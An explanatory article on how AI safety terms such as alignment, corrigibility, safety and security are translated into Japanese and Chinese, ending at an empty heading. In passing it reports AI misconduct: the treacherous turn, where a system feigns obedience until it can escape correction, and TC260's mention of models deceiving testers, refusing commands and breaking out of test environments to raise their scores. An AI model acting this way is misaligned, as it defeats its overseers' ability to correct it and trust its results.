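# Translating AI Safety Terms into Other Languages

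## The English terms and the ways of carrying them into another language

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues goals that nobody wanted. Researchers in the United States and Britain coined much of its vocabulary in English, and most of the specialised terms are less than twenty-five years old. Lawmakers, engineers, journalists and researchers elsewhere need the same terms in Chinese, Japanese, French, German, Spanish and other languages, but often find no ready equivalent. A translator can borrow the English word by its sound, translate the term part by part, extend the meaning of an existing word or coin a new one, and each choice changes what readers understand. The most important terms are alignment, safety, security, corrigibility and existential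 risk.

### Where the five terms come from

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that its designers or users intend. The word entered the field in 2014, but it is still unclear who chose it. A forum post, *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, traces it to "the value alignment problem", a phrase in a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *AI alignment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, also credits Russell. But a contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* asked Russell in person, and he denied coining the name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, changed its own term from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" at about the same time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in the same thread that drafts of its research agenda used the old term on 23 October 2014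 and the new one by 20 November. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the fixed phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016.

The terms *safety* and *security* came to AI from older branches of engineering, which had already defined them. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (*Cǐ ānquán fēi bǐ ānquán*, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), collects several of these definitions for Chinese engineers, whose word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both ideas. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write standards, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Security is the protection of a system, its data and its users against attackers and misuse. The standard ISO/IEC 27000 divides information security into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

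Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft flight control, give a quick test for telling safety and security apart in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). In their field's classical usage, they write, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. An autopilot that pushes an aircraft's nose down because one sensor has failed is a safety problem, while a thief copying a company's model is a security problem. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) draws the same contrast.

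Zhao also adopts the test but notes that it is not a complete definition. Many incidents involve harm in both directions. If an attacker breaks into a train's control system and disables the brakes, the surroundings harm the system, which then harms its surroundings. The test is therefore better at classifying each step of an incident than the incident as a whole.

Corrigibility is the property of an AI system that does not resist when its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use a slightly stricter definition. A corrigible system must cooperate with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite a goal-directed agent's default incentives to resist, and must meet further conditions such as not deceiving its programmers. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the paper's first release in October 2014, still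 described the topic as a problem in "Friendly AI". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the word more broadly in an essay also entitled *Corrigibility*. He credits the concept to Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and the name to Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety.

Miles took the uncommon English adjective "corrigible", whose dictionary sense, "capable of being corrected", is weaker than the technical one. Soares and colleagues point out that ordinary software is already correctable, since programmers who find a bug stop the program and change it. They worry about a system capable enough to interfere with the people correcting it. A translator who uses the local word for "correctable" therefore describes only a property that ordinary software already has.

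The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) sorts risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The definition therefore includes outcomes in which humanity survives but is permanently crippled. It excludes a conventional world war, since people could eventually recover from it. Other writers have since proposed rival definitions.

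### What English leaves open

The meaning of "safety" varies even in English. Bloomfield and Rushby remark that people in AI use the word for a wide range of harms, well beyond what a flight-control engineer would mean by it. Recent papers also define it in conflicting ways. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) counts an unacceptable outcome as a safety matter whether its cause is accidental or adversarial, while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) ties safety to unintended harm in non-adversarial conditions. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and somebody gets hurt, this is a safety failure under the broad definition but looks more like a security failure under the narrow one. Institutions also change their terms. Zhao recounts that in February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute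 to stress national security and criminal misuse.

"Alignment" is a harder case because people use it in two senses. The forum post *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* calls them "aimability" and "goalcraft". Aimability is getting an AI system to do what its creator, owner or user intends, whether or not that is good. Goalcraft is working out which goals would lead to the best outcomes. A system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned only in the first sense. The post's author ran Twitter polls in which people split fairly evenly between the two meanings. Informal polls of one person's followers are weak evidence about a whole field, but MIRI's publications also show both uses. Its December 2014 agenda called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, while a new agenda in July 2016 used the word as shorthand for "aligned with the interests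 of the operators".

Jha and colleagues find three competing ideals of alignment in the machine-learning literature. On one view, a system is aligned if it reliably does the task its developers and users set. On another, it is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable social trends, such as misinformation or inequality, even when it works exactly as designed. On the third, held by people who worry about a takeover by very capable future systems, alignment depends on what such a system is ultimately trying to bring about. These ideals can conflict in practice. If a chatbot makes fewer false statements, it is more reliable and probably spreads less misinformation, which counts as progress on the first two views. Researchers who fear a takeover may object that the same change makes a possibly misaligned system more competent.

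Even the phrase "aligned with human values" leaves much unsettled. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) observes that alignment papers often leave "values" undefined and trust readers to fill in the meaning. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of five things a system might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined at all. That is a fair description of the noun on its own, but it is probably too strong for a translator's purposes, since many papers do say what they mean by it.

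Language Log's *Alignment*, a July 2025 post on a linguistics blog, cited a conference's call for papers on AI alignment as an example of an old word gaining new meanings. The post suggested that the new use may have been influenced by Dungeons & Dragons, the role-playing game in which a character's "alignment" is a moral position such as lawful good or chaotic evil. One reader replied that alignment was something garages do to new tires for an extra fee. A follow-up, Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, identified a closer precedent in a 1976 paper by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt, who wrote of alignment between people's conduct and what their culture expects of them.

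These associations happen to divide along the same line as aimability and goalcraft. In the mechanical sense, wheels are aligned when somebody adjusts them to a specification that has no moral content. Arbital explains the AI term in a similar way, comparing alignment to pointing a rocket in a direction. For the game and the sociologists, being aligned means standing on a certain side or living up to shared norms. An English reader can hold both senses at once without noticing, but a translator often can't keep both, because the candidate words in another language may mean "adjusted to" or "in agreement with" but seldom both.

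Context sometimes makes clear which sense of "alignment" is meant. Jha and colleagues quote the European Union's AI Act on "alignment with human intent", where "intent" indicates the sense. Many texts use only "alignment research" or "an aligned model", which leave it open. Translators can also mistake who has to adjust to whom. Bensinger finds the phrase "value alignment" confusing because people can take it to mean that humans and AI systems each have values and that the two sides must be brought together. In the usual technical sense, only the AI system has to adjust. If a language has separate verbs for mutual and one-sided adjustment, the translator has to choose between them.

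### Loanword, calque, meaning extension and coinage

Translators have four basic routes, which they can combine. The routes differ mainly in how precise the resulting term is, how much a newcomer understands at first sight, and how easy the term is to search for. Zhao, who argues for a new Chinese word for security, adds that a good term should produce derivatives. English has *align*, *aligned*, *misaligned* and *misalignment*, and a translation that cannot form a similar set of words will soon become awkward in a text.

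A loanword takes over the sound of the foreign word. Japanese does this constantly and has a script for it, katakana, as in エージェント (*ējento*, "agent"). The translator does not have to interpret the term, so whatever the English author left open stays open, which is useful for a word as unsettled as alignment. But newcomers get only a string of syllables and must learn the concept elsewhere. Searching for the loanword usually works well because few people use it for anything else, though variant spellings can split the results. Searching works less well when the language has already borrowed the word in another sense. Japanese readers of financial news know ソブリン (*soburin*, "sovereign") from government debt, but in AI safety it has to mean an AI system that acts on its own in pursuit of large, open-ended goals.

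A calque is a part-by-part translation of a term. For example, the Japanese 知能爆発 (*chinō bakuhatsu*, "intelligence" plus "explosion") translates *intelligence explosion*, the idea that AI systems could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Readers can see how the term is built, and those who know the English can usually work back to it. A calque also tends to be easy to search for, because the combination is new even when its parts are common. It misleads readers when one of its parts has a stronger meaning of its own in the new language, and nothing warns them of this.

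Meaning extension gives an existing native word a new technical sense. It is the easiest route for newcomers, who already know the word and can inflect it, but also the riskiest for precision, because the word keeps its old sense. The old sense also fills up search results, as happens in English with *alignment*. Language Log found about 1.2 million results for the word in research publications from 2010 to 2014, before "AI alignment" had become a fixed phrase. Anyone looking for the AI literature has to add "AI" to the search, which misses papers that don't include it.

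Coinage means making a new word, or reassigning an old one, to fill a gap. In English, Miles could give *corrigibility* a new meaning because almost nobody was using the existing adjective. Zhao proposes doing the same in Chinese with 安保 (*anbao*, "protection, guarding"), a word from public order and diplomacy that would stand for security alone. The boundary between coinage and meaning extension is blurry, and depends mostly on how widely the old word was already used. A coinage can be very precise and very easy to search for, but hardly anyone understands it at first, and its success depends on other people adopting it. *Aimability* and *goalcraft* would clear up much of the confusion around *alignment*, but they have not replaced that term. Zhao answers a related worry, that 安保 does not sound like a computing term, by pointing out that *firewall* came from construction and *sandbox* from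 children's play.

### A worked example: *Superintelligence* in Japanese

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), on what might happen if machines outperformed human minds, illustrates these choices well because its translator had to deal with dozens of new terms at once. Issa Rice's *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* lists thirty of them, with Japanese renderings for all but one. Rice wanted to make Japanese discussions of AI safety easier to find online, since searching for the book's title would miss writers who never mention it and return shops selling it.

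| English term | Japanese rendering | Reading and literal sense | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonality thesis | 直交仮説 | *chokkō kasetsu*, "orthogonality hypothesis" | calque |
| mindcrime | マインド・クライム | *maindo kuraimu*, the English sounds | loanword |
| fast takeoff | ファストな離陸 | *fasuto na ririku*, borrowed "fast" plus the Japanese word for an aircraft taking off | hybrid |
| treacherous turn | 面従腹背 | *menjū fukuhai*, "the face obeys, the belly turns its back" | meaning extension of an idiom |
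| differential technological development | 技術開発の差別的進展 | *gijutsu kaihatsu no sabetsuteki shinten*, "discriminatory progress of technological development" | calque |
| timeless decision theory | タイムレス決定論 | *taimuresu ketteiron*, borrowed "timeless" plus "determinism" | hybrid |

The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. In the Japanese term 直交仮説, 直交 is the ordinary mathematical word for "at right angles", so Japanese readers who know some mathematics understand it exactly as their English counterparts understand "orthogonality". 仮説 means "hypothesis", which is a little more tentative than "thesis", but little else is lost. The full compound is distinctive enough to search for, although 直交 alone would bring up geometry.

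*Mindcrime* is Bostrom's word for wrongs done to conscious minds that exist inside a computer, such as simulated people who suffer. A Japanese reader could infer almost nothing about this meaning from the loanword マインド・クライム. The English word is not much clearer, and many English readers would guess that it means something like Orwell's thoughtcrime. The loanword keeps the term recognizable but also obscure, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a word this rare.

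ファストな離陸 is a stranger translation. It renders *fast takeoff*, a quick passage from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The translator used the Japanese word for an aircraft's takeoff, 離陸, but spelled out the English sound of "fast", though Japanese has its own words for fast. People writing about airports are unlikely to use this odd mixture, so the whole phrase is easier to search for than 離陸 alone.

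For *treacherous turn*, the translator took the opposite approach and chose a common idiom, 面従腹背, which describes someone who obeys to your face and defies you in private. Soares and colleagues summarise the English term as describing an AI system that does what its programmers want only until it is powerful enough to escape correction, and then pursues its own goal. Any educated reader of Japanese understands the idiom at once, and it may be the most vivid rendering on the list. Rice notes that because the phrase is so common, search results for it will not be about AI safety. It also loses part of the meaning, because it describes a lasting state of concealed disobedience, while Bostrom's term refers to the moment when the concealment ends. A reader who knows only the Japanese could miss that the danger depends on a change in the system's power.

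Two other entries show how translating a term part by part can mislead. *Differential technological development* is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Its Japanese rendering uses 差別的 for "differential", but in everyday Japanese that word usually means "discriminatory", in the sense of prejudice, so a newcomer may take the phrase for a complaint about unfairness. The rendering of *timeless decision theory* uses 決定論, the standard philosophical word for determinism (the doctrine that prior causes fix every event). Decision theory, the study of rational choice, is normally called 決定理論 (*kettei riron*), so omitting the one character 理 leads readers and web searches to the wrong subject.

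Across the whole list, twenty-one of the twenty-nine terms with a rendering are translated using at least one borrowed word or foreign name. For a few terms, the translator gave two versions. *Oracle*, Bostrom's name for an AI that only answers questions, appears both as オラクル (*orakuru*), which copies the sound, and as 託宣 (*takusen*), a message from a god. Rice also found that the book and Wikipedia differ on *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. The book has 整合性のある外挿的意志 (*seigōsei no aru gaisōteki ishi*, "consistent extrapolative will") and Wikipedia has 一貫推定意志 (*ikkan suitei ishi*, "consistent estimated will"), so someone who searches for one will miss writers who use the other.

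Rice's list gives *control problem* as コントロール問題 (*kontorōru mondai*) but has no entry for *alignment* or *corrigibility*. Researchers were only beginning to use those two words in 2014, when Bostrom's book came out, and Japanese writers had to find terms for them elsewhere.

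## Safety and security in Chinese: one word for both

Chinese already had a word for safety, 安全 (*anquan*, from 安 "peaceful" and 全 "whole"), but it also means security. A neighbouring word usually makes clear which is meant. 国家安全 (*guojia anquan*, "national *anquan*") is national security, 网络安全 (*wangluo anquan*, "network *anquan*") is cybersecurity, and 功能安全 (*gongneng anquan*, "function *anquan*") is functional safety, the engineering of control systems so that their faults don't hurt anyone. But 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*, "artificial intelligence *anquan*") can mean AI safety, AI security or both.

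A translator working from Chinese into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" where the author used one word for both. A translator working into Chinese normally loses the distinction the English author made.

### From Chinese into English

In February 2024 China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, published rules for companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in China. Their Chinese title is 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 (*shengchengshi rengong zhineng fuwu anquan jiben yaoqiu*, "basic *anquan* requirements for generative AI services"). The drafters translated *anquan* (安全) as "security" in their own English title. Five weeks later the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a full translation titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative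 Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

CSET explained the change in a translator's note. It chose "safety" in most cases because the drafters mainly discuss how to prevent accidents and unforeseen problems, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. But it wrote "security risks" where the drafters warn that people could use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, and it kept the customary "data security" and "cybersecurity". In one sentence of the translation, providers must do "other safety work" on cybersecurity and data security. This makes security sound like a branch of safety, which may confuse English readers but probably not Chinese readers, who are used to one word for both.

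"Safety" seems a better translation than the drafters' "security", though CSET's stated reason for the change fits only part of the document. The drafters had some grounds for their choice, since they sit on a cybersecurity committee and rely for their definitions on GB/T 25069-2022, the national glossary of information security. But few of the rules concern attackers. A company must not train its model on a source if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information", it must have a licence for any open-source data, and it must write annotation rules for thirty-one kinds of risk. These rules are closer to what English-speaking internet companies call content safety than to accident prevention.

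Translators at DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, had made the opposite choice five years earlier. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which contains excerpts from a white paper by the Chinese think tank CAICT, uses "AI security" almost throughout. Some of the results are odd. The white paper mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an early attempt to make AI "more secure", though the laws forbid robots to harm people and so are a safety measure on almost any definition. Algorithms that nobody can explain become "algorithmic security risks", and unemployment caused by automation becomes a "societal security" risk. Using one English word does help readers, who can usually work back to the Chinese. But the translators made an exception in a passage on self-driving cars and smart homes, where they wrote "safety supervision pilots", presumably because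 "security" would have suggested locks and cameras.

Concordia AI (安远AI, *Anyuan AI*), an organisation that tracks AI safety work in China, prefers to show the ambiguity in its translations. In *State of AI Safety in China*, Zhou, Ng and Tse (2024) translate 人工智能安全 as "AI safety/security" wherever the sense is unclear. The distinction matters to their report because it covers only safety. They excluded the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers, the data security of models, and the physical security of the sites where companies develop AI. They found nearly fifteen Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced systems. Counting every paper on 安全 would have given a higher but much less useful figure, because it would have included security research.

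The two organisations also define the boundary between safety and security differently. CSET puts deliberate abuse under security, while Zhou and colleagues put misuse under safety and keep "security" for protecting AI systems from attack and compromise. So when a Chinese official warns that terrorists might use a chatbot to make a chemical weapon, the right translation is "security" under CSET's definitions and "safety" under Concordia's. Both translators understand the Chinese but disagree about the English terms. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* and other papers show that writers in English have not agreed on the boundary either.

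CSET has since moved towards using both words. In an overview of its translations from December 2025, CSET (2025) describes draft standards on data annotation and training data, both called 安全规范 (*anquan guifan*, "*anquan* specifications") in Chinese, as rules for "safety and security". This is safer than choosing one word, but while Concordia's slash shows that the Chinese is ambiguous, "safety and security" implies that the drafters had two things in mind, which may not be true. The most informative solution is probably to choose one word and print 安全 beside it, though anyone who quotes only the English will leave that information out.

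### The governance framework in its official English

TC260 has also had to translate its own AI Safety Governance Framework, which sorts the risks of AI and recommends measures against them. The committee released the first version in September 2024, the second in 2025 and the third on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report on the website of the Xinhua news agency. TC260 supplied the English text of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and printed Chinese and English together in its *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), so the English reflects the committee's own choices.

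The word 安全 appears twice on the cover of version 3.0, translated as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. In the table of contents, 安全 appears in twenty-one headings, and the English uses "safety" in every one. The English is less consistent for 衍生 (*yansheng*, "derived"), which is "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

The running text is much less regular, as in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). The table below pairs Chinese phrases from version 3.0 with the committee's English wording, taken from the headings of version 3.0 or from matching passages of version 1.0.

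| Chinese phrase | Reading and literal sense | Official English | 安全 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 人工智能安全治理 | *rengong zhineng anquan zhili*, "AI *anquan* governance" | AI safety governance | safety |
| 内生安全风险 | *neisheng anquan fengxian*, "inborn *anquan* risks" | inherent safety risks | safety |
| 安全、可靠、公平、透明 | *anquan, kekao, gongping, touming*, "*anquan*, reliable, fair, transparent" | safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent | safety |
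| 发展和安全并重 | *fazhan he anquan bingzhong*, "development and *anquan* weighed equally" | equal emphasis on development and security | security |
| 国家安全 | *guojia anquan*, "national *anquan*" | national security | security |
| 数据安全 | *shuju anquan*, "data *anquan*" | data security | security |
| 供应链安全 | *gongyinglian anquan*, "supply chain *anquan*" | supply chain security | security |

The choice between "safety" and "security" seems to depend on the neighbouring words. Where Chinese policy already had a phrase with a customary English equivalent, such as national security or data security, the committee kept it. Where the phrase was about AI itself, the committee wrote "safety". This is a sensible way to produce readable English, but the choice has little to do with the kind of harm. Under "AI's inherent safety risks", version 1.0 lists the theft of model parameters, adversarial attacks and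 backdoors, all of which an engineer would call security problems. Elsewhere, in a passage that mentions self-driving cars and automated diagnosis, an AI model's mistakes pose "security threats" to people's "personal safety". The directional test that Bloomfield and Rushby proposed would reverse both labels.

In a few places the committee used both words. Version 1.0 has "safety and security risks", which almost certainly translates a single 安全. It also has a sentence on emergency response that separates "AI safety hazards" from "AI security threats". Engineers writing in English also pair hazards with safety and threats with security, so whoever translated the sentence clearly knew the difference, though nothing in the rest of the document suggests this.

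One committee used "security" in the English title of its rules for generative AI in February 2024 and "safety" in the English title of its framework that September. The intended readers may explain the change. Companies in China have to follow the rules, while the framework is partly an appeal for international cooperation, and foreign governments had by then held a summit on "AI safety". The English words in these titles are weak evidence about policy. They don't show that China moved from a security view of AI to a safety view in those seven months, because the Chinese word stayed the same.

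News reports made the confusion worse. When version 1.0 came out, Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) described principles for managing "the security of AI", one of which was to be prudent "to ensure safety". China Daily's *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024) said the framework would help create a "secure, reliable, fair and transparent" ecosystem, while Xinhua and TC260 used "safe" instead of "secure". A year later, China Daily switched to the official title when it reported on version 2.0 in *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025). But the web page of a longer article, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), still links to a story about the "security governance framework" just below a mention of the safety framework. A newcomer could not tell from the wording that these are two versions of one document.

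Lawyers and compliance staff face the same difficulty. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), an American law firm's note to clients, uses "Security" but prints the Chinese title next to it, so readers can check the translation. *China* (DataGuidance, 2024), from a regulatory news service, has "safety governance framework" in the headline and "Security Governance Framework" in the first sentence. Readers can find the framework more reliably by searching for both English words or for the Chinese title.

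Chinese researchers are no more consistent when they translate their own work. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) and Li, Qi and Fang wrote papers on the risks of generative AI for the same journal, 中国工程科学 (*Zhongguo gongcheng kexue*, "Chinese engineering science"), and two of the authors, Qi Jiayin and Fang Binxing, worked on both. In the title of Jia's paper, 安全治理 (*anquan zhili*, "*anquan* governance") becomes "Security Governance" in English, while in Li's, 安全风险 (*anquan fengxian*, "*anquan* risk") becomes "Safety Risk". Gui (2024), who works at a Chinese testing centre for information security, wrote in the first sentence of an English abstract that AI "Safety governance" has to follow "endogenous security characteristics". The Chinese sentence uses 安全 both times. It's hard to believe that any of these authors meant to mark a distinction, since either English word can translate 安全.

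### From English into Chinese

English authors often do mean to distinguish safety from security. On 2 November 2023, during the first AI Safety Summit, the British government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025, it renamed the body the AI Security Institute to signal new priorities, but kept the initials AISI. Zhao opens with this case and leaves both names in English even in the Chinese text. The usual Chinese translation of either name is 人工智能安全研究所 (*rengong zhineng anquan yanjiusuo*, "AI *anquan* research institute"), so translating them literally would hide the change.

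A Chinese reporter cannot translate the name change, but can add the English words in brackets or explain the change in a sentence. If somebody later translates 人工智能安全研究所 back into English, the likely result is "AI Safety Institute", a name the institute gave up in February 2025.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued guidelines for "secure AI system development", on protecting AI systems against attackers. Their Chinese edition, *安全AI系统开发指南* (2024), translates "secure AI" as 安全AI (*anquan AI*). This is also the natural Chinese for "safe AI", and Zhao's glossary lists it with that meaning. A Chinese engineer could reasonably expect the guide to explain how to stop AI systems from hurting people.

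The guide's list of contributors has the same problem on a smaller scale. It names 乔治敦大学安全与新兴技术中心 (*Qiaozhidun daxue anquan yu xinxing jishu zhongxin*, "Georgetown University *anquan* and emerging technology centre") and 斯坦福大学人工智能安全中心 (*Sitanfu daxue rengong zhineng anquan zhongxin*, "Stanford University AI *anquan* centre"). In English, Georgetown's centre has "Security" in its name and Stanford's has "Safety", but the Chinese names use *anquan* for both. This hardly matters in a list of contributors, but it might in a contract or a technical requirement.

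### Zhao's proposal: 安保 for security

Xingyu Zhao of Wuhan University's School of Cyber Science and Engineering published the proposal in May 2026. Zhao would keep 安全 for safety, with 安全性 (*anquanxing*, "*anquan*-ness") for the property of a system. Security would become 安保 (*anbao*), with 安保性 (*anbaoxing*) for the property. AI security would then be 人工智能安保 (*rengong zhineng anbao*), and a Chinese newspaper could report that the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name.

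Zhao complains that Chinese engineers have to infer the distinction from context every time, because no single word marks it in titles, keywords, course names, requirement forms or review checklists. Zhao doesn't suggest that they confuse the two ideas. Compounds such as 信息安全 (*xinxi anquan*, "information security") and 网络安全 (cybersecurity) help, but neither is a general term that also covers guards at a data centre, the supply chain, access control, or a con artist who tricks an employee into revealing a password. The compounds are also translated inconsistently. Three national standards for vehicles have 信息安全 in their Chinese titles and "cybersecurity" in their English ones.

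The proposal changes the word for security rather than safety because established safety terms already use *anquan*. Functional safety is called 功能安全 in a family of standards, and the safety of a function that works as designed but not well enough is called 预期功能安全 (*yuqi gongneng anquan*, "expected-function *anquan*"). A new word for safety would separate the general idea from these terms. But security also has established terms, as Zhao admits, and by the same reasoning they count against the proposal.

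For the new word, Zhao considered several candidates:

- 安防 (*anfang*, "*an* defence") sounds natural in some compounds, but Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms, video surveillance and door locks. Zhao finds it too narrow for cryptography or for protecting model weights.
- 保密性 (*baomixing*, "secrecy-keeping") covers only confidentiality, and leaves out integrity and availability.
- 安全防护 (*anquan fanghu*, "*anquan* protection") explains the idea well enough but is too long to build other terms from.

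安保 has the advantage that diplomats and officials already use it for security, as in 安保条约 (*anbao tiaoyue*, "security treaty") or the name of a mechanism that China and Peru set up to protect Chinese staff and projects. It also forms compounds easily. A closer precedent, which Zhao does not mention, is 核安保 (*he anbao*), the established Chinese term for nuclear security.

Phrases that need both words are the clearest argument for the proposal. *Safety-security co-assurance* is the practice of building the case that a system is safe alongside the case that it is secure, with regular exchanges between the two teams. In current Chinese it becomes 安全-安全协同保证 (*anquan-anquan xietong baozheng*, "*anquan-anquan* joint assurance"). *Security-informed safety*, taking possible attacks into account when arguing that a system is safe, becomes something like "*anquan*-aware *anquan*". Zhao's versions are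 安全-安保协同保障 (*anquan-anbao xietong baozhang*) and 安保知情安全 (*anbao zhiqing anquan*, "*anbao*-informed *anquan*"). The second is clumsy, but a reader can tell that it relates two different things.

Zhao also argues that using one word for both safety and security can hide real dangers, and gives the example of a self-driving car. Its developers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, which claims that the system has a countermeasure for every hazardous scenario they have identified. The car checks the digital signature on each over-the-air software update, but an attacker gets past this check and installs an update that alters a threshold in the car's perception system. The car might then, for instance, no longer react to a pedestrian it has only partly recognised. The list of hazards may still be complete, but the safety claim is now false. Assurance specialists call a fact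 that undermines a claim a defeater. If the review documents describe everything as 安全问题 (*anquan wenti*, "*anquan* issues"), Zhao says, reviewers may ask only whether the developers covered all the hazards, and never ask for a model of possible attackers, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on suppliers.

This could happen, but the example is hypothetical and Zhao cites no review in which it did. Having one word might also help, because a reviewer who has to look for 安全问题 is free to look for both kinds, while in a company with separate safety and security departments, neither may check for the attack. English-speaking engineers have had two words for decades and still have this problem. Zhao cites Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, who found that safety and security specialists differ in their processes, information, language and professional philosophy, which makes joint work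 difficult. A separate word would make it easier to write "security" on a checklist, but someone would still have to think of adding it.

Under Zhao's proposal, laws, standards and institutions would keep their official names, so China's 网络安全法 (*wangluo anquan fa*, "Cybersecurity Law") would stay as it is. In their own analysis, writers would give the English word in brackets at first use, avoid using 安全 alone to mean security in titles, abstracts and keywords, and write 安全性与安保性 (*anquanxing yu anbaoxing*) when they mean both. Writing for the general public could continue as before. Zhao also asks writers to cite the proposal instead of repeating its argument, and to use the new terms in bilingual glossaries, dataset labels, course outlines and reviewers' comments, so that others can find a growing set of examples.

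Even Zhao, who criticizes the use of 安全 for both safety and security, does not avoid it consistently. After announcing that security will be 安保 from then on, Zhao describes a road-vehicle standard as dealing with 网络安保工程 (*wangluo anbao gongcheng*, "cybersecurity engineering") and, later in the same sentence, with 网络安全风险 (*wangluo anquan fengxian*, "cybersecurity risks").

### Three objections

Zhao answers three objections. The first, which Zhao considers the strongest, is that the old terms are already established in laws, textbooks, university department names and industrial qualifications. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can start with double naming, which gives the official term and the new one together. Zhao also argues that reform is more urgent because the old terms are established, since their ambiguity is being built into databases and forms. Zhao adds that the new word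 will spread if it saves effort and disappear otherwise.

That answer is reasonable for engineering papers but less helpful for AI policy, where the texts that most need translating are the laws, standards and official frameworks that Zhao exempts. CSET would still have had to choose a word for the generative AI rules. Double naming would also mean that students see 网络安全 in the law and 网络安保 in the lecture, and have to learn that the two mean the same thing.

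The second objection is that 安保 does not sound like a computing term. Zhao replies with the comparison to *firewall* and *sandbox*, and adds that the word's association with public order is useful because security now involves organisations and infrastructure as much as algorithms. This is the weakest of the three replies. *Firewall* did not have to displace a word that every programmer already used. Zhao also rejected 安防 as too closely tied to physical protection, but 安保 has similar ties, as the example of guarding Chinese projects in Peru suggests. The two words differ in degree, and asking ordinary Chinese readers would be a better way to judge that difference than arguing from first principles.

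Some engineers see no point in separating safety from security because the two are so intertwined. Zhao replies that causes, symptoms and treatments are also intertwined in medicine, yet doctors still need separate words for them. This reply is convincing because the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" is a substantial claim about how attacks lead to accidents, but it becomes a tautology when one word means both.

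A harder problem, which Zhao doesn't raise as an objection, is that separate words for safety and security are useful only if people agree on what each covers. Zhao's glossary includes resistance to misuse in AI security, while Zhou and colleagues treat misuse as a safety issue. A Chinese translator who adopted 安保 would face that dispute, which everyone can currently avoid because 安全 is vague.

TC260's September 2026 framework, published four months after the proposal, uses 安全 for both safety and security, as Zhao's exemption for official texts would allow. Under the heading 模型安全风险 (*moxing anquan fengxian*, "model *anquan* risks"), the committee lists invented answers, attacks through malicious instructions, and models that deceive their testers or refuse a user's commands. In Zhao's vocabulary, invented answers would be a matter of 安全 and malicious instructions a matter of 安保. Models that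 deceive or disobey are harder to classify. The committee cites reports of models that broke out of a test environment and intruded into real outside systems to improve their scores. The harm runs from the system to its surroundings, which makes it a safety problem. But Zhao also describes safety as the field where the source of risk is not an adversary with goals and the ability to adapt, and a model that hacks its way out of a test closely resembles such an adversary.

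## What "AI safety" covers in Chinese policy documents

"AI safety" may be a correct translation of 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) and still mislead readers about which harms the Chinese author meant. To many people who follow the subject in English, the phrase suggests catastrophes, such as a model escaping human control or helping somebody build a biological weapon. For years, 安全 in Chinese official writing about AI mostly meant control of the content that AI produces. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that the two meanings have begun to overlap. Alex Colville, a researcher on Chinese media and technology, thinks foreign readers see more overlap than there is.

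### The case for growing overlap

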